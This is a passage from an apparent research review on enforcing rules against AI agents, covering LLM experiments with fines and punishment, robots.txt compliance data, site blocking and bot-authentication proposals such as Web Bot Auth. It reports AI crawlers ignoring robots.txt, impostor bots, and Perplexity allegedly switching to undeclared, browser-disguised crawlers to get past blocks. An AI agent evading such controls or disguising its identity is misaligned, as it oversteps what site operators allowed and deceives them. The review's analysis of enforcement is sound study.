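| MiniMax M2.7 | 100 | 100 | 79 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100 | 100 | 68 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100 | 96 | 91 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100 | 93 | 71 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100 | 88 | 79 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 96 | 84 | 100 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83 | 62 | 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100 | 48 | 48 |
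| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 34 | 18 |

Mentioning the small fine reduced compliance in seven of the twelve models, drastically in two. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study by Gneezy and Rustichini, in which more parents collected their children late after daycare centres began fining them for it, apparently because they now saw lateness as something they could pay for. The comparison is reasonable, but the added text also revealed that enforcement was weak, and the experiment does not separate the effect of that information from the effect of putting a price on breaking the rules.

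Expected cost alone does not explain these models' choices. With a likely fine of three times the saving, a cost-minimising assistant would have bought from a certified supplier, yet Gemini 3 Flash did so in only 18% of trials. The word "optional" apparently influenced its choices more than the money did. Mistral Small complied in every trial.

The employer would have paid the fine, so a model that responded to it was protecting its principal's money. An operator that can only make principals pay needs agents to respond this way. The results also suggest that an operator with weak enforcement may do better to state a flat prohibition than to publish the odds and size of the fine. But no assistant in this experiment ever paid a fine, so the results cannot show how an agent behaves after one.

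### Paying to punish others

In some experiments the agents decide whether to have sanctions. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapts a public-goods game that economists had run with people. In each of 15 rounds, seven copies of a model each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a common pot. The game multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally. If all seven share one pot, an agent gets back about 0.23 tokens for each token it contributes, so a selfish agent contributes nothing, although everyone would be better off if all contributed everything.

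Before contributing, each agent chooses between two groups with separate pots. Members of one group get another 20 tokens, which they can keep or spend on sanctions. A member can spend one token to take three from another member or to give that member one. The other group has no sanctions. Agents see what everyone did in recent rounds, but the names change every round, so no agent can build a reputation.

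| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Contributed 5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (earlier study) | 18.3 | 93% | 1.66 | not given |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 30% |
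| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 69% |

The human figures for the whole group's contributions and for choice of group are not strictly comparable, because the figures for choice of group come from the final rounds only. Still, people and models used sanctions very differently. People punished more often than they rewarded, while Llama, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o almost never punished and cooperated anyway. The threat of punishment may have contributed to this cooperation, but these models could just as well have been inclined to cooperate from the start. The models trained to reason at length before answering contributed less, and several of them often avoided the group with sanctions. All of these models are now old, and their successors may play differently.

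*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) tested more directly whether adding punishment to a game raises contributions. Punishment did not raise them at any model size, although it does sustain cooperation among people. Being punished in one round also had almost no correlation with punishing others in the next (between −0.13 and +0.12), so the agents did not seem to retaliate.

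Other games had mixed results. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, simulated a marketplace of 18 agents. In one version, agents could pay to punish cheats. According to the review *Guardrails Between Agents*, a mediator that guaranteed both sides of each trade worked better than either this punishment or a court that checked complaints against a public ledger. But the same review mentions a donation game in which costly punishment helped agents built on one model to keep cooperating. Whether punishment works on language-model agents thus seems to depend a good deal on the model and its instructions.

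### Agents with real principals

The agents in all these experiments act on a prompt and have no principal. When the town punished Anchor, nobody lost money or rewrote Anchor's profile afterwards. A reseller whose agent lost its account would notice the missing consoles and could change the agent's instructions, replace the model or give up. Simulated societies leave out this response, which may be the main way sanctions change what real agents do.

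They also make misconduct easier to provoke. Anchor's crimes took place in a game that offered tools for punching and arson, and half of Ye and Steinhardt's agents were designed to be bad. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) instead gave agents realistic tasks with little encouragement to misbehave, and violations were rare. Violations became more common when breaking the rule was more useful for completing the task, and this had a larger effect than raising the stakes. An operator might therefore prevent more violations by making the permitted route work well than by threatening punishment. For example, a shopping agent has less reason to pose as a person if it can place its order while identifying itself as an agent.

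Simulations are more informative about the enforcement system. If agents misuse a reporting tool against rivals in a simulated market, an operator should expect the same on a real platform where agents compete and can report each other. An operator can also learn with little effort that a rule such as Backfire removes honest reporters. But the researchers chose what share of the simulated agents cheat, so that share is not an estimate of how many agents cheat on the Web.

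None of these experiments let a removed agent come back under a new name, and none readmitted one to see whether it had improved. A better test would give each agent an owner with real money at stake, suspend the agent for a violation, let the owner revise its instructions, and observe its conduct after it returned. Telling only some owners the reason for the suspension would show whether the explanation matters. Letting some owners open new accounts immediately would show how many still revise the agent when they could bring it back under a new name instead.

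## What measurements of websites show

Researchers can change the rules of a real website and check its logs to see which bots obey, although they can't set in advance how many of the visiting agents will cheat. Most of the rules they have tested this way are in a text file called robots.txt.

### A norm with no sanction

A crawler is a bot that follows links from page to page and downloads what it finds. Since 1994, web developers have used a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which parts of a site they may visit. Each entry in the file applies to one bot or to all bots. Many files also set a minimum wait between requests, although this is not in the official standard. A shop could let Google's crawler read everything but ask all other bots to skip its customer reviews and wait 30 seconds between pages.

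AI companies now give their bots a different name for each job. OpenAI's GPTBot collects training data, OAI-SearchBot indexes pages for search, and ChatGPT-User fetches a page when someone asks ChatGPT about it. A site can therefore forbid GPTBot and allow the other two.

Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) points out that, according to the standard, the rules "are not a form of access authorization". A server delivers forbidden pages just as it delivers permitted ones unless the operator adds another barrier. In the terms of the organ example, robots.txt is a read-only server, because it publishes norms and a bot loses nothing by ignoring them.

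### What sites request

In August and September 2025, 10.6% of the million most popular websites disallowed GPTBot entirely, according to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025). Among the top thousand, the share was 25.2%. Fewer sites disallowed bots that fetch pages for a user. For example, 6.5% of the million disallowed ChatGPT-User.

News publishers exclude AI bots far more often. In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2026) compared 3,369 news sites that a media-rating organisation rates as reliable with 710 that it rates as sources of misinformation. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60% of the reliable ones completely excluded at least one AI bot, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The share for reliable sites had been 23% in September 2023.

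Startups, by contrast, rarely exclude AI bots. Mehri and colleagues drew a random sample of young software and finance companies and read the files of 569 of them on October 7, 2026. Of these files, 467 mentioned no AI bot, 18 excluded a bot that collects training data, and only 3 excluded an AI search crawler. These companies want customers to find them, so they have little reason to turn search bots away. The researchers' company sells measurements of how visible a business is in AI answers, but the researchers fixed their method before collecting the data.

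Site owners also react to misconduct by making stricter requests in robots.txt, though a crawler can ignore these too. In June 2024, the press reported that the crawler of Perplexity, an AI search company, was ignoring the file. The next month, 26 of the reliable news sites changed their rules from partly admitting the crawler to excluding it.

### What bots do

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested whether bots obeyed robots.txt on their university's websites. Over 40 days, they collected about 3.9 million requests to 36 sites and identified 130 bots that declared a name. On one busy site, they recorded how bots behaved under the usual, permissive file and then under three stricter versions, each in place for two weeks.

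1. Every bot should wait 30 seconds between requests.
2. Bots should visit only one section of the site, which scrapers often target anyway.
3. Bots should not visit any page.

The second and third versions exempted eight bots, mostly from search engines. Kim and colleagues measured compliance with the first version as the share of gaps between requests that lasted at least 30 seconds. They measured compliance with the second as the share of requests that went to permitted pages, and with the third as the share that went to robots.txt itself, which bots may always read. The table gives the results in percent, with busier bots counting for more.

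| Type of bot | Wait 30 seconds | One section only | Stay away |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistants | 91 | 13 | 100 |
| AI data scrapers | 56 | 35 | 77 |
| AI search crawlers | 90 | 67 | 35 |
| Crawlers for search-ranking tools | 65 | 83 | 64 |
| Search engine crawlers | 78 | 37 | 19 |
| Fetchers, such as link previewers | 93 | 28 | 38 |
| Intelligence gatherers | 81 | 37 | 9 |
| Headless browsers | 4 | 28 | 1 |
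| Other | 49 | 12 | 2 |
| Average | 62 | 31 | 26 |

Headless browsers, which run without a visible window and are a common tool for scraping, complied least. Kim and colleagues conclude that bots are less likely to obey stricter rules. The averages fit this conclusion, but they partly reflect what bots would have done without the rules. Many bots already left 30 seconds between requests before anyone asked them to, and a bot that made a single request counted as fully compliant.

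Comparing each bot's behaviour before and after a rule appeared gives better evidence of whether the rule had any effect. Among the most active bots, six waited significantly more often after the first version appeared. Twelve complied with the second version significantly more often than they happened to before it appeared, and twelve did so with the third. By this measure, each of the two stricter rules influenced more bots than the request to wait, although one bot that responded to the third version still sent only about 1% of its requests to the permitted file.

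Some rows also depend on very few bots. The figures for AI assistants are identical to those for ChatGPT-User, which mostly ignored the limit to one section but obeyed the complete ban. GPTBot followed the same pattern, with 31% compliance with the limit and 100% with the ban. Amazon's and Anthropic's crawlers complied fully with both rules.

### Bots that never look

A bot cannot follow a rule it has not read. Of the bots that Kim and colleagues examined, 9 of 34 never opened robots.txt while the first version was in force, and 15 of 47 never opened it during each of the other two versions. Others read it so rarely that they could miss a new rule for a long time. Fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers checked the file at least once a week. These bots resemble the agents that Kampik and colleagues call unaware of norms, and a threat written into the file would not deter them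 either.

False names make compliance harder to judge. A scraper that called itself Googlebot would have received Googlebot's exemption. Kim and colleagues looked for traffic that used a well-known bot's name but came from networks the real bot rarely uses. They found likely impostors of 18 bots, usually with only a handful of requests per bot. For Googlebot, 33 of 9,103 visits were suspect. The university had already filtered out many impostors before they reached the logs, so a less protected site would probably see more.

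The experiment took place on one site at one university, and the versions of the file were tested one after another without a comparison site. A bot that changed its habits in February for some other reason would appear to have reacted to the new file. A larger problem is that the data don't identify bots that declare no name. Known bots made 317,532 of the 761,956 visits, and the rest came from an unknown mixture of people and undeclared bots. If bots that hide their identity also comply less often, which seems likely, compliance among all bots is lower than the rates in the table.

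*Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Savage and colleagues, 2024) reports a smaller test with a more favourable result. Seven AI crawlers visited the researchers' site, and the six whose developers had promised to respect robots.txt did so. ByteDance had made no such promise, and its crawler, Bytespider, did not respect the file.

More recent figures come from TollBit, a company that charges AI bots for access to publishers' sites and so benefits from concern about scraping. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reports that 13.26% of AI bots' requests violated robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3% in an earlier period. PPC Land reported that, in TollBit's data for the first half of 2026, about 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached forbidden pages.

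Relevant Audience's *TollBit finds 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached URLs* reports that OpenAI's documentation now says "robots.txt rules may not apply" to ChatGPT-User because a person asked for the page, while Anthropic's says all three of its bots comply with robots.txt. ChatGPT-User's perfect score for staying away in early 2025 may therefore no longer reflect its behavior.

### Sites that refuse

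An operator that wants more than voluntary compliance can have its server refuse requests. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, measured how often sites do this. In October 2026 they requested pages from each of 4,705 popular sites several times within a minute or two, changing only the name their program gave. They counted a refusal only if the site served the same page when the name given was Chrome.

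| Name given | Sites that refused |
|---|---|
| Firefox (an ordinary browser) | 0.5% |
| An unknown research bot | 5.7% |
| Claude-User | 17.7% |
| Perplexity-User | 20.3% |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2% |
| Googlebot | 21.6% |
| GPTBot | 26.2% |
| ClaudeBot | 27.8% |

The researchers' program only imitated Googlebot, and sites can check whether a request comes from an address that Google has published. This would explain why so many sites refused it, even though most site owners want Google to list them. The same applies to the program's imitations of AI bots. When Chen and colleagues had Anthropic's real fetcher request 180 pages that had refused their imitation of it, the fetcher received 77% and declined to load another 14%, while the sites blocked only 2%. The table therefore overstates how often sites refuse Anthropic's own agent. It is a better guide to how sites treat a small developer's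 agent that identifies itself honestly but has no recognised address.

An unrecognised agent has a reason to stop identifying itself honestly. Every site in one subsample admitted a full browser, but 19.3% of them refused the same browser once it called itself ChatGPT-User. On these sites, an unrecognised agent that obeys the rule to declare itself is more likely to be punished, whereas deterrence requires that obeying the rule make punishment less likely.

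Refusals also have little to do with the published rules. For bots that fetch pages for a user, 88% of refusals came from sites whose robots.txt allowed the bot, and 62% of the sites that forbade such a bot served it anyway. News publishers are more consistent. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that 47% of the reliable news sites that refused two of Anthropic's bot names also excluded both in robots.txt.

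Most of these refusals are not sanctions in the strict sense, because the site blocks the bot because of its name, before it has done anything. The refusals do contain bots, and they can leave the bots' users worse off. When Chen and colleagues had language models answer questions from a refusal page, the answers nearly always differed materially from those based on the real page. But a user who sees only the answer may not realise that a site refused the agent, and would then have no reason to change the agent's behaviour.

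### Legitimate visitors

Blocking also affects bots that few operators would want to punish. Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026), in *Detecting Bot Detection*, visited the 10,000 most popular sites with four set-ups of the automated browsers that researchers use to study Web privacy and security. Sites blocked three of the set-ups on about 7% of visits and the fourth, a headless version of Chromium, on 15.2%. The paper attributes the blocking to bot detection for 82% of the blocked sites. The other 18% blocked every set-up, perhaps because of the visitor's location or a faulty server.

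The fourth set-up's requests identified it as headless. When the researchers removed this identifier and returned to the sites that had blocked only that set-up, 75% of the sites that responded let it in. As with the AI bots, many sites reacted to how the visitor identified itself.

These blocks can distort research without anyone noticing. A study of online tracking, for example, may describe only the sites that allow bots. Gundelach and colleagues reviewed 81 published studies that used automated browsers and found that 83% did not discuss blocking.

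Neither study measured how often sites block people. Chen and colleagues found that only 0.2% of sites refused an additional visit that identified itself as Chrome, but they had already excluded sites that refused Chrome the first time, and their visitor was also a program, not a person. To measure its false alarm rate, an operator would need to learn which of the visitors it refused were human, and those visitors usually leave without reporting the error.

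### Slowing and charging

A site can slow a bot down or make it do extra computation instead of refusing it. It can limit how many requests each visitor may make, or require the visitor's computer to solve a time-consuming calculation before it serves a page. Some sites use "tarpits", which feed a scraper an endless supply of fake pages. These methods waste a scraper's time even if it doesn't identify itself, but a required calculation also delays people.

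Researchers can learn little from outside a site about how often sites slow bots down. About 7% of the failed requests that Chen and colleagues counted as refusals of AI bots were timeouts, where no page arrived within 25 seconds. Some of these sites may have slowed the bot deliberately, and others may have ignored it. The researchers also waited two seconds between requests to the same site, so they would rarely have reached a limit meant for faster bots.

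Charging is easier to see because the Web has a standard response code, 402, that means "payment required". Code 402 made up 3.9% of the refusals of AI bots, compared with 82% for the code that forbids access. TollBit reported that the number of times bots reached its paywall rose by around 360% between the first and second quarters of 2025. This figure counts demands for payment, whether or not the bot paid. A bot that does not pay gets no page.

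Charging a bot for each page has a different purpose from fining it. The publisher is content for the bot to return as often as it pays, and a developer that pays has broken no rule. But the publisher still has to recognise bots, since one that passes for a person reads the page for free.

### Enforcement by a few networks

Many operators leave these decisions to the content delivery network that relays their traffic. The network acts like the proxy in the organ example, but at a much larger scale. Gundelach and colleagues looked at address records for the million most popular domains, and Cloudflare, the largest such network, accounts for 40% of the records they could match to a network.

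The networks also do most of the blocking. Two of them, Cloudflare and Akamai, serve 49% of the sites in Chen and colleagues' sample but account for 75% of the refusals. They seem to follow different policies. Sites behind Akamai refused the unknown research bot 32% of the time and ChatGPT-User 45% of the time, which suggests that Akamai restricts bots in general. Sites behind Cloudflare refused the same two bots 0.9% and 27% of the time, which suggests a rule that targets the names of AI bots.

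Cloudflare began to block AI crawlers by default in July 2025, according to *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026). Site owners might welcome this partly because AI companies send them few visitors for the number of pages they crawl. In Cloudflare's data from that time, Google's crawler read about 14 pages for every visitor that Google sent to a site, while OpenAI's read 1,700 and Anthropic's 73,000.

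Cloudflare has since started to write its customers' rules as well. In August 2026 it introduced a feature that rewrites a site's robots.txt to match the owner's settings, and sites that carry advertising now disallow AI training by default (Rijo, 2026, *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training*). Manic (2026) notes in *Cloudflare Will Write Your Robots.txt, And It Has A Point* that there are only three settings, which cannot express a separate policy for each crawler.

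Since September 15, new sites also block by default bots that fetch pages for a user, on pages with advertising, according to Atalaya AI's *Cloudflare says allow, but AI crawlers are still blocked* (2026), a guide for site owners. An owner who has never opened the settings may therefore be turning away customers' assistants. Such defaults may explain some of the mismatch between what sites publish and what they enforce.

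Cloudflare also judges the bots themselves. On the same day, it announced an "Accountable" designation as part of a model agreed with Apple, Google and Microsoft. Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) presents the model as a way for sites to stay in search results while disallowing AI training. Southern's *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* (2026) reported that Google and Apple already honoured the training opt-out, while Bing's support for it in robots.txt was still pending. In Nardin and colleagues' model of sanctioning, Cloudflare now does part of the work of the Legislator, Detector, Evaluator and Executor for a large share of the Web.

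### Cloudflare against Perplexity

In August 2025 Cloudflare used this position to punish the well-known company Perplexity. Customers had complained that Perplexity could still read their sites after they had forbidden its bots in robots.txt and blocked those bots. Corral, Singhal and colleagues describe Cloudflare's investigation in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*. Cloudflare registered new domains that no search engine had indexed, forbade all bots there, and blocked both of Perplexity's declared bots. When Cloudflare's staff asked Perplexity about these domains, it still gave detailed answers about their content.

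Cloudflare concluded that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, Perplexity switched to undeclared ones disguised as an ordinary browser. It estimated that the undeclared crawlers made 3 to 6 million requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million from the declared ones. In the same test, ChatGPT stopped crawling when robots.txt disallowed it or when it reached a block page, and no undeclared crawlers followed.

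In response, Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and added the undeclared crawler to a blocking rule that all its customers can use, including those who pay nothing.

In *Agents or Bots?* (2025), Perplexity rejected the accusation. It argued that its assistant fetches a page only when a user's question requires it and does not store the page or train on it, so it is not crawling. It also said that Cloudflare had confused it with other customers of Browserbase, a company that runs browsers for AI agents. By its account, Perplexity sent fewer than 45,000 requests a day through Browserbase, and the millions of other requests were unrelated to it. It warned of a "two-tiered internet" in which access depends on whether infrastructure companies approve of a person's tools.

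The reply casts some doubt on Cloudflare's count of requests. Outsiders cannot check that count, because Cloudflare said only that it had recognised the crawler through machine learning and network signals. But the reply does not explain how Perplexity could describe pages on unlisted domains that blocked its declared bots. Perplexity's own limited use of Browserbase might explain this, in which case Cloudflare would have been right that undeclared access took place but wrong about how much.

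Each company also had an interest in the outcome. Cloudflare sells bot management, as iTnews noted in *Cloudflare and Perplexity slug it out over alleged AI bot block evasion*, and Perplexity's product depends on reading other people's pages.

Perplexity also disputed whether the norm applied. Fast Company Middle East observed that the company did not deny bypassing robots.txt but defended it, arguing that a site that would show a page to a person should show it to that person's bot. OpenAI's documentation now makes a similar exception for ChatGPT-User, but that bot identifies itself, so a site that disagrees can still refuse it.

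Cloudflare's two measures affect different traffic. The blocking rule contains the undeclared crawler for as long as Cloudflare can recognise it. Removing Perplexity from the list is a true sanction, and it puts at risk the much larger traffic that Perplexity sends under its own name. It can deter a company that values this access, but not a scraper that has never declared itself and so has no such status to lose.

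Browserbase responded to the dispute in *Billions of agents, one internet*, arguing that agents will identify themselves only if sites do not harm them indiscriminately for doing so. Chen and colleagues' results from October 2026 suggest that agents without a recognised address do face this problem. The results do not show whether Cloudflare's sanction had a lasting effect. Sites refused the name Perplexity-User about as often as ChatGPT-User, but the researchers' own program used both names, so the comparison cannot show how sites treated the real Perplexity.

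## Identifying agents so that a sanction reaches the right party

Perplexity argued in part that Cloudflare had blamed it for other companies' requests. Outsiders could not settle the question, because neither the name in a Web request nor the network address it comes from reliably shows who sent it. Engineers and researchers have proposed better ways for agents to identify themselves, but most have seen little use. The proposals are therefore better evidence of what an operator could learn from identification than of how well it works in practice.

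### Names and addresses

If an impostor misbehaves under a well-known bot's name and a site blocks that name, the site punishes the real bot, as Nottingham points out in *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* (2026), and the impostor can avoid the block by picking another name.

Network addresses are harder to fake, so sites mostly block by address. But many agents run on rented cloud computers and share addresses with unrelated users. A block then shuts out everyone who uses the address, including anyone who rents it later, and they don't learn why they were blocked or what they could do about it. Meanwhile, the violator can rent another address. A well-behaved bot that changes hosting companies also loses the good reputation attached to its old address.

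A developer can avoid this by buying its own addresses, but they are expensive and may come with a previous owner's bad reputation. It could also agree on a password with each site. That works for a few partners but not for an agent that might visit any site on the Web.

### How Web Bot Auth works

Web Bot Auth is a protocol that lets an agent sign its requests. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes the current version. The agent's developer makes the signatures with a private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone can check them with the matching public key.

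Suppose a company runs a shopping assistant called Basket from basket.example, and a customer asks Basket for the price of a games console at shop.example.

1. The company has already created a key pair and published the public key in a file on basket.example. This file is the key directory, and its location is the same on every domain.
2. Basket adds three headers, or labelled lines, to its request for the console's page. *Signature-Agent* gives the address basket.example. *Signature-Input* lists the parts of the request that Basket has signed, the key it used, and when the signature begins and expires. *Signature* holds the signature itself, which must cover at least the shop's domain and the Signature-Agent header.
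3. The shop's server reads the Signature-Agent header and fetches the directory from basket.example, unless it has a recent copy.
4. The server finds the right key in the directory, uses it to check the signature, and makes sure that the signature has not expired.
5. If the check succeeds, the server attributes the request to basket.example and applies the shop's policy for that address. It might send the page, limit how many more Basket can request, or refuse.

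If the directory is unavailable, the server can't verify the signature. Meunier and Major advise sites to treat such a request as unverified rather than forged.

A server that skips part of step 4 can blame the wrong party. Suppose a scraper publishes a key on its own domain, and the shop's server saves it in a single list with everyone else's keys. The scraper then signs a request with this key but writes basket.example in the Signature-Agent header. If the server checks only whether it knows the key, it accepts the signature and attributes the request to Basket. Basket's developer cannot detect or prevent this, because the server never looks at Basket's directory. Meunier and Major therefore require servers to check that the key belongs to the address in that header.

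Signatures can also be copied. If Basket signs only the shop's domain and the Signature-Agent header, any party that obtains the signature, such as a badly run proxy, can attach it to a different request to the same shop until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of at most 24 hours, and they encourage but don't require agents to sign the address of the page. Even a signature that covers the address doesn't cover the contents of an order unless the agent adds a digest, a short code computed from those contents. A shop that wants to punish agents for what they order should therefore require a digest, because without one an agent could plausibly deny having placed the order.

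A request can also carry two signatures, one from the agent and one from the company whose remote browser it uses, such as Browserbase. This might have helped in the Perplexity dispute, because a site could have distinguished Perplexity's requests from those of Browserbase's other customers if they had all signed.

### Status and use

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the Internet's technical standards, set up a working group for Web Bot Auth in October 2025. The group planned to submit its main specifications for approval by April 2026, according to its page, IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*. But at a November 2025 meeting in Montréal, several participants asked the group to define the problem first, and the chairs skipped the detailed proposals, according to the minutes (IETF, 2025). The draft by Meunier and Major became a working-group document on September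 1, 2026. It is still not a standard, and the group can change or abandon it.

Some companies already use the protocol. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* states that Google signs some requests from its Google-Agent, under the address agent.bot.goog. Search Engine Journal reported that Google also advises sites to keep checking names and network addresses. According to *web-bot-auth*, a guide on a personal blog, Cloudflare verifies signatures for its customers and recommends that signatures expire after about a minute.

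### What a blocked agent loses

A valid signature proves that someone with a key published at basket.example signed those parts of the request. It does not prove that Basket behaves well, that a particular customer sent the request, or that Basket's developer has no other keys and addresses. Meunier and Major acknowledge that "nothing stops an Agent from abandoning a URL and standing up another one". They designed the protocol for honest agents that want sites to recognise them.

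If the shop blocks basket.example, Basket's developer can stop signing or publish a key at a new address. Whether the block harms the developer depends on how the shop treats other visitors.

| Unsigned bots | Signed bots the shop doesn't know | What the block costs Basket |
|---|---|---|
| Full access | Full access | Almost nothing, since it can stop signing or change its address |
| Full access | Limited access | Almost nothing, since it can stop signing |
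| Limited access | Full access | The price of a new address |
| Limited access | Limited access | The access it had earned under its old address |

Only the last policy makes the block a serious penalty, and it is hard to apply. People's browsers do not sign requests either, so the shop can limit unsigned bots only if it can tell them from people. Web Bot Auth does not help with this. Meunier and Major stress that a site can infer nothing about the sender from a missing signature, and the working group's charter excludes methods for detecting bots that do not take part. A site could instead demand identification only from visitors whose behaviour looks automated, such as those that send many requests in quick succession. This would catch many crawlers, but an agent that visits once to buy two consoles might go unnoticed.

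A new address is also cheap. The developer who owns basket.example can create any number of subdomains, each with its own directory. If the shop treats them all as one agent, the developer can re-enter by registering another domain for a small fee, so a block costs no more than that fee. The shop therefore has to give unfamiliar addresses less access until they have built up a record, a version of Friedman and Resnick's dues. Web Bot Auth makes such a record possible because Basket can change its keys or its hosting company and the shop will still recognize it as the same agent. Web Bot Auth thus helps enforcement mainly by giving honest agents a reputation they can lose, and does little to expose dishonest ones.

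### One agent, many customers

Even a block that works may punish the wrong people. Basket signs every customer's requests with the same key. If a reseller uses Basket to get around the shop's limit of two consoles, the shop sees only basket.example, and blocking that address shuts out all of Basket's other customers. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes this problem of an agent that acts for many people and hides them from the server.

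Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, describes one remedy, a Hashed User ID, which lets a site act against a single account behind a shared agent. A hash is a code computed from other data, here a user's identifier. With it, the shop could refuse the reseller and continue to serve everyone else. But the shop would have to trust Basket's developer to always send the same code for the same person, and a reseller who opened a second account with Basket might well get a second code. Rijo also reported that a new coalition, which has not named its members, is taking agent identity to the IETF. The Web Bot Auth group's charter does not cover this work because it excludes authenticating end users.

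### Registries of agents

A signature gives the shop an address but does not describe the agent behind it. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes that each developer publish a "card" describing the agent. Almost every field is optional, but the card can include the agent's name, purpose and contact address, how many requests to expect, and whether the agent fetches pages for users or crawls by itself.

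Developers write their own cards, so a card is only a claim, but it can still help a site decide on a sanction. For example, if a card lists the robots.txt rules that the agent follows and the site finds the agent breaking one, the site can hold the developer to that statement. The card's contact address also lets the site warn the developer before blocking the agent.

A registry, in this proposal, is a list of the addresses of such cards. Anyone can publish one, even as a file on the code-sharing site GitHub. The keeper of a registry can offer to notify sites whenever it adds or removes an agent. If many shops admitted only the agents on one list, removal would end an agent's access to all of them at about the same time, a much greater loss than a block by one shop. This works only if the developer can't easily get back on the list under another address.

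Guerreiro and colleagues describe how a registry's keeper announces that it has removed an agent, but not what would justify a removal or how a developer could appeal. They also let keepers restrict who can see the list, so a developer might notice that shops have started refusing its agent but be unable to find out that a registry dropped it.

### Linking an agent to someone responsible

Other researchers want identifiers to lead to a person or company. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes identifiers for single instances of an AI system, such as one chat session, that let other parties look up information about the instance. The paper warns that after an incident, an investigator may not know whom to investigate. It argues that identifiers are most justified where an AI system can do a lot of harm, for example by moving money or contacting people. *Visibility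 into AI Agents* (2024) similarly suggests marking selected outputs, such as purchases, with an identifier that links them to the agent's user, its developer and the company that deployed it.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* compares such an identifier to the number an operating system gives each running program, which lets the system stop one program without stopping the rest. A shop could suspend one session of Basket instead of the whole service. This stops the session but hardly deters anyone, because the session would have ended soon anyway and the customer can start another. To deter the reseller, the shop must be able to trace the identifier to the reseller.

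A credential that its issuer can revoke would provide this link. The issuer would check who a company is, give it one credential for all its agents, and revoke the credential after a serious breach. The company could not start again with a new credential, because the issuer would recognise the company. As with the certificate in the organ example, revocation hurts the company only if sites require the credential.

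Web Bot Auth has no such issuer and no revocation, so the shop can refuse Basket's key but cannot cancel it. If a thief steals the key, Basket's developer can delete it from the directory, but sites will keep accepting it until their saved copies of the directory expire, which takes a day in one of Meunier and Major's examples. Until then, the shop will blame Basket for whatever the thief does. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* also warns that identifiers can be stolen and that attackers could use them to target particular agents and their users.

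The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) concluded that it was too early to tell whether such systems would be effective or practical at scale. That still seems right, because an identifier's value to an operator depends on how carefully somebody checks applicants, and none of these proposals includes a test of this on a large number of agents.

### The objection from anonymity

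Some participants in the IETF's work do not want sites to be able to recognise individual bots. At the Montréal meeting, Daniel Gillmor imagined a bot from the consumer organisation Consumer Reports that checks what prices a shop shows to an anonymous person. If the bot has to identify itself, the shop can block it or show it different prices. Rescorla and Barnes (2026) add in *Anonymous Bot Authentication* that government sites might block bots that track law enforcement activity, and employment or housing sites might block bots that look for discrimination. People would also no longer be able to read the Web anonymously with automated tools.

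Nottingham reports a worry that a standard for authenticating bots could lead to a Web where every bot has to authenticate itself. Meunier and Major say that signing is voluntary, because an agent that doesn't want to identify itself can use something else and their protocol gives sites no grounds for treating unsigned requests differently. But signatures support sanctions only where agents that refuse to sign get worse access, and signing there is voluntary in name only.

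Signing can also expose people to tracking, because a key that belongs to one person lets sites recognise that person on every visit. Meunier and Major suggest that keys represent a company or a role instead. This protects the customers of a large assistant, who share its key, but not someone who runs their own agent at home.

### Credentials that do not name their holder

Rescorla and Barnes propose a way for an agent to show that it belongs to an approved group without showing which member it is.

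1. The agent's developer registers with an "anchor", an organisation that checks applicants against a published policy. It might require them to be registered companies or to own a domain name. The anchor gives each successful applicant a signed endorsement.
2. When the agent first visits a site, it proves that it has an endorsement from this anchor and has not yet used it there during the current period. It does so with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing anything else.
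3. The site gives the agent a credential that is good for a limited number of requests.
4. The agent presents the credential whenever it returns. The site learns that the visitor is one of the anchor's clients, but not which one, and cannot use the credential to connect one visit with another.

The design is at an early stage and has had little security analysis. The working group still planned to spend 40 minutes on it at its July 2026 meeting, as much as on Web Bot Auth (IETF agenda, 2026). Cloudflare, Mozilla, Google and Microsoft are also developing PACT, a related protocol for verifying legitimate visitors without tracking them, as Constantin reported in *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* (2026).

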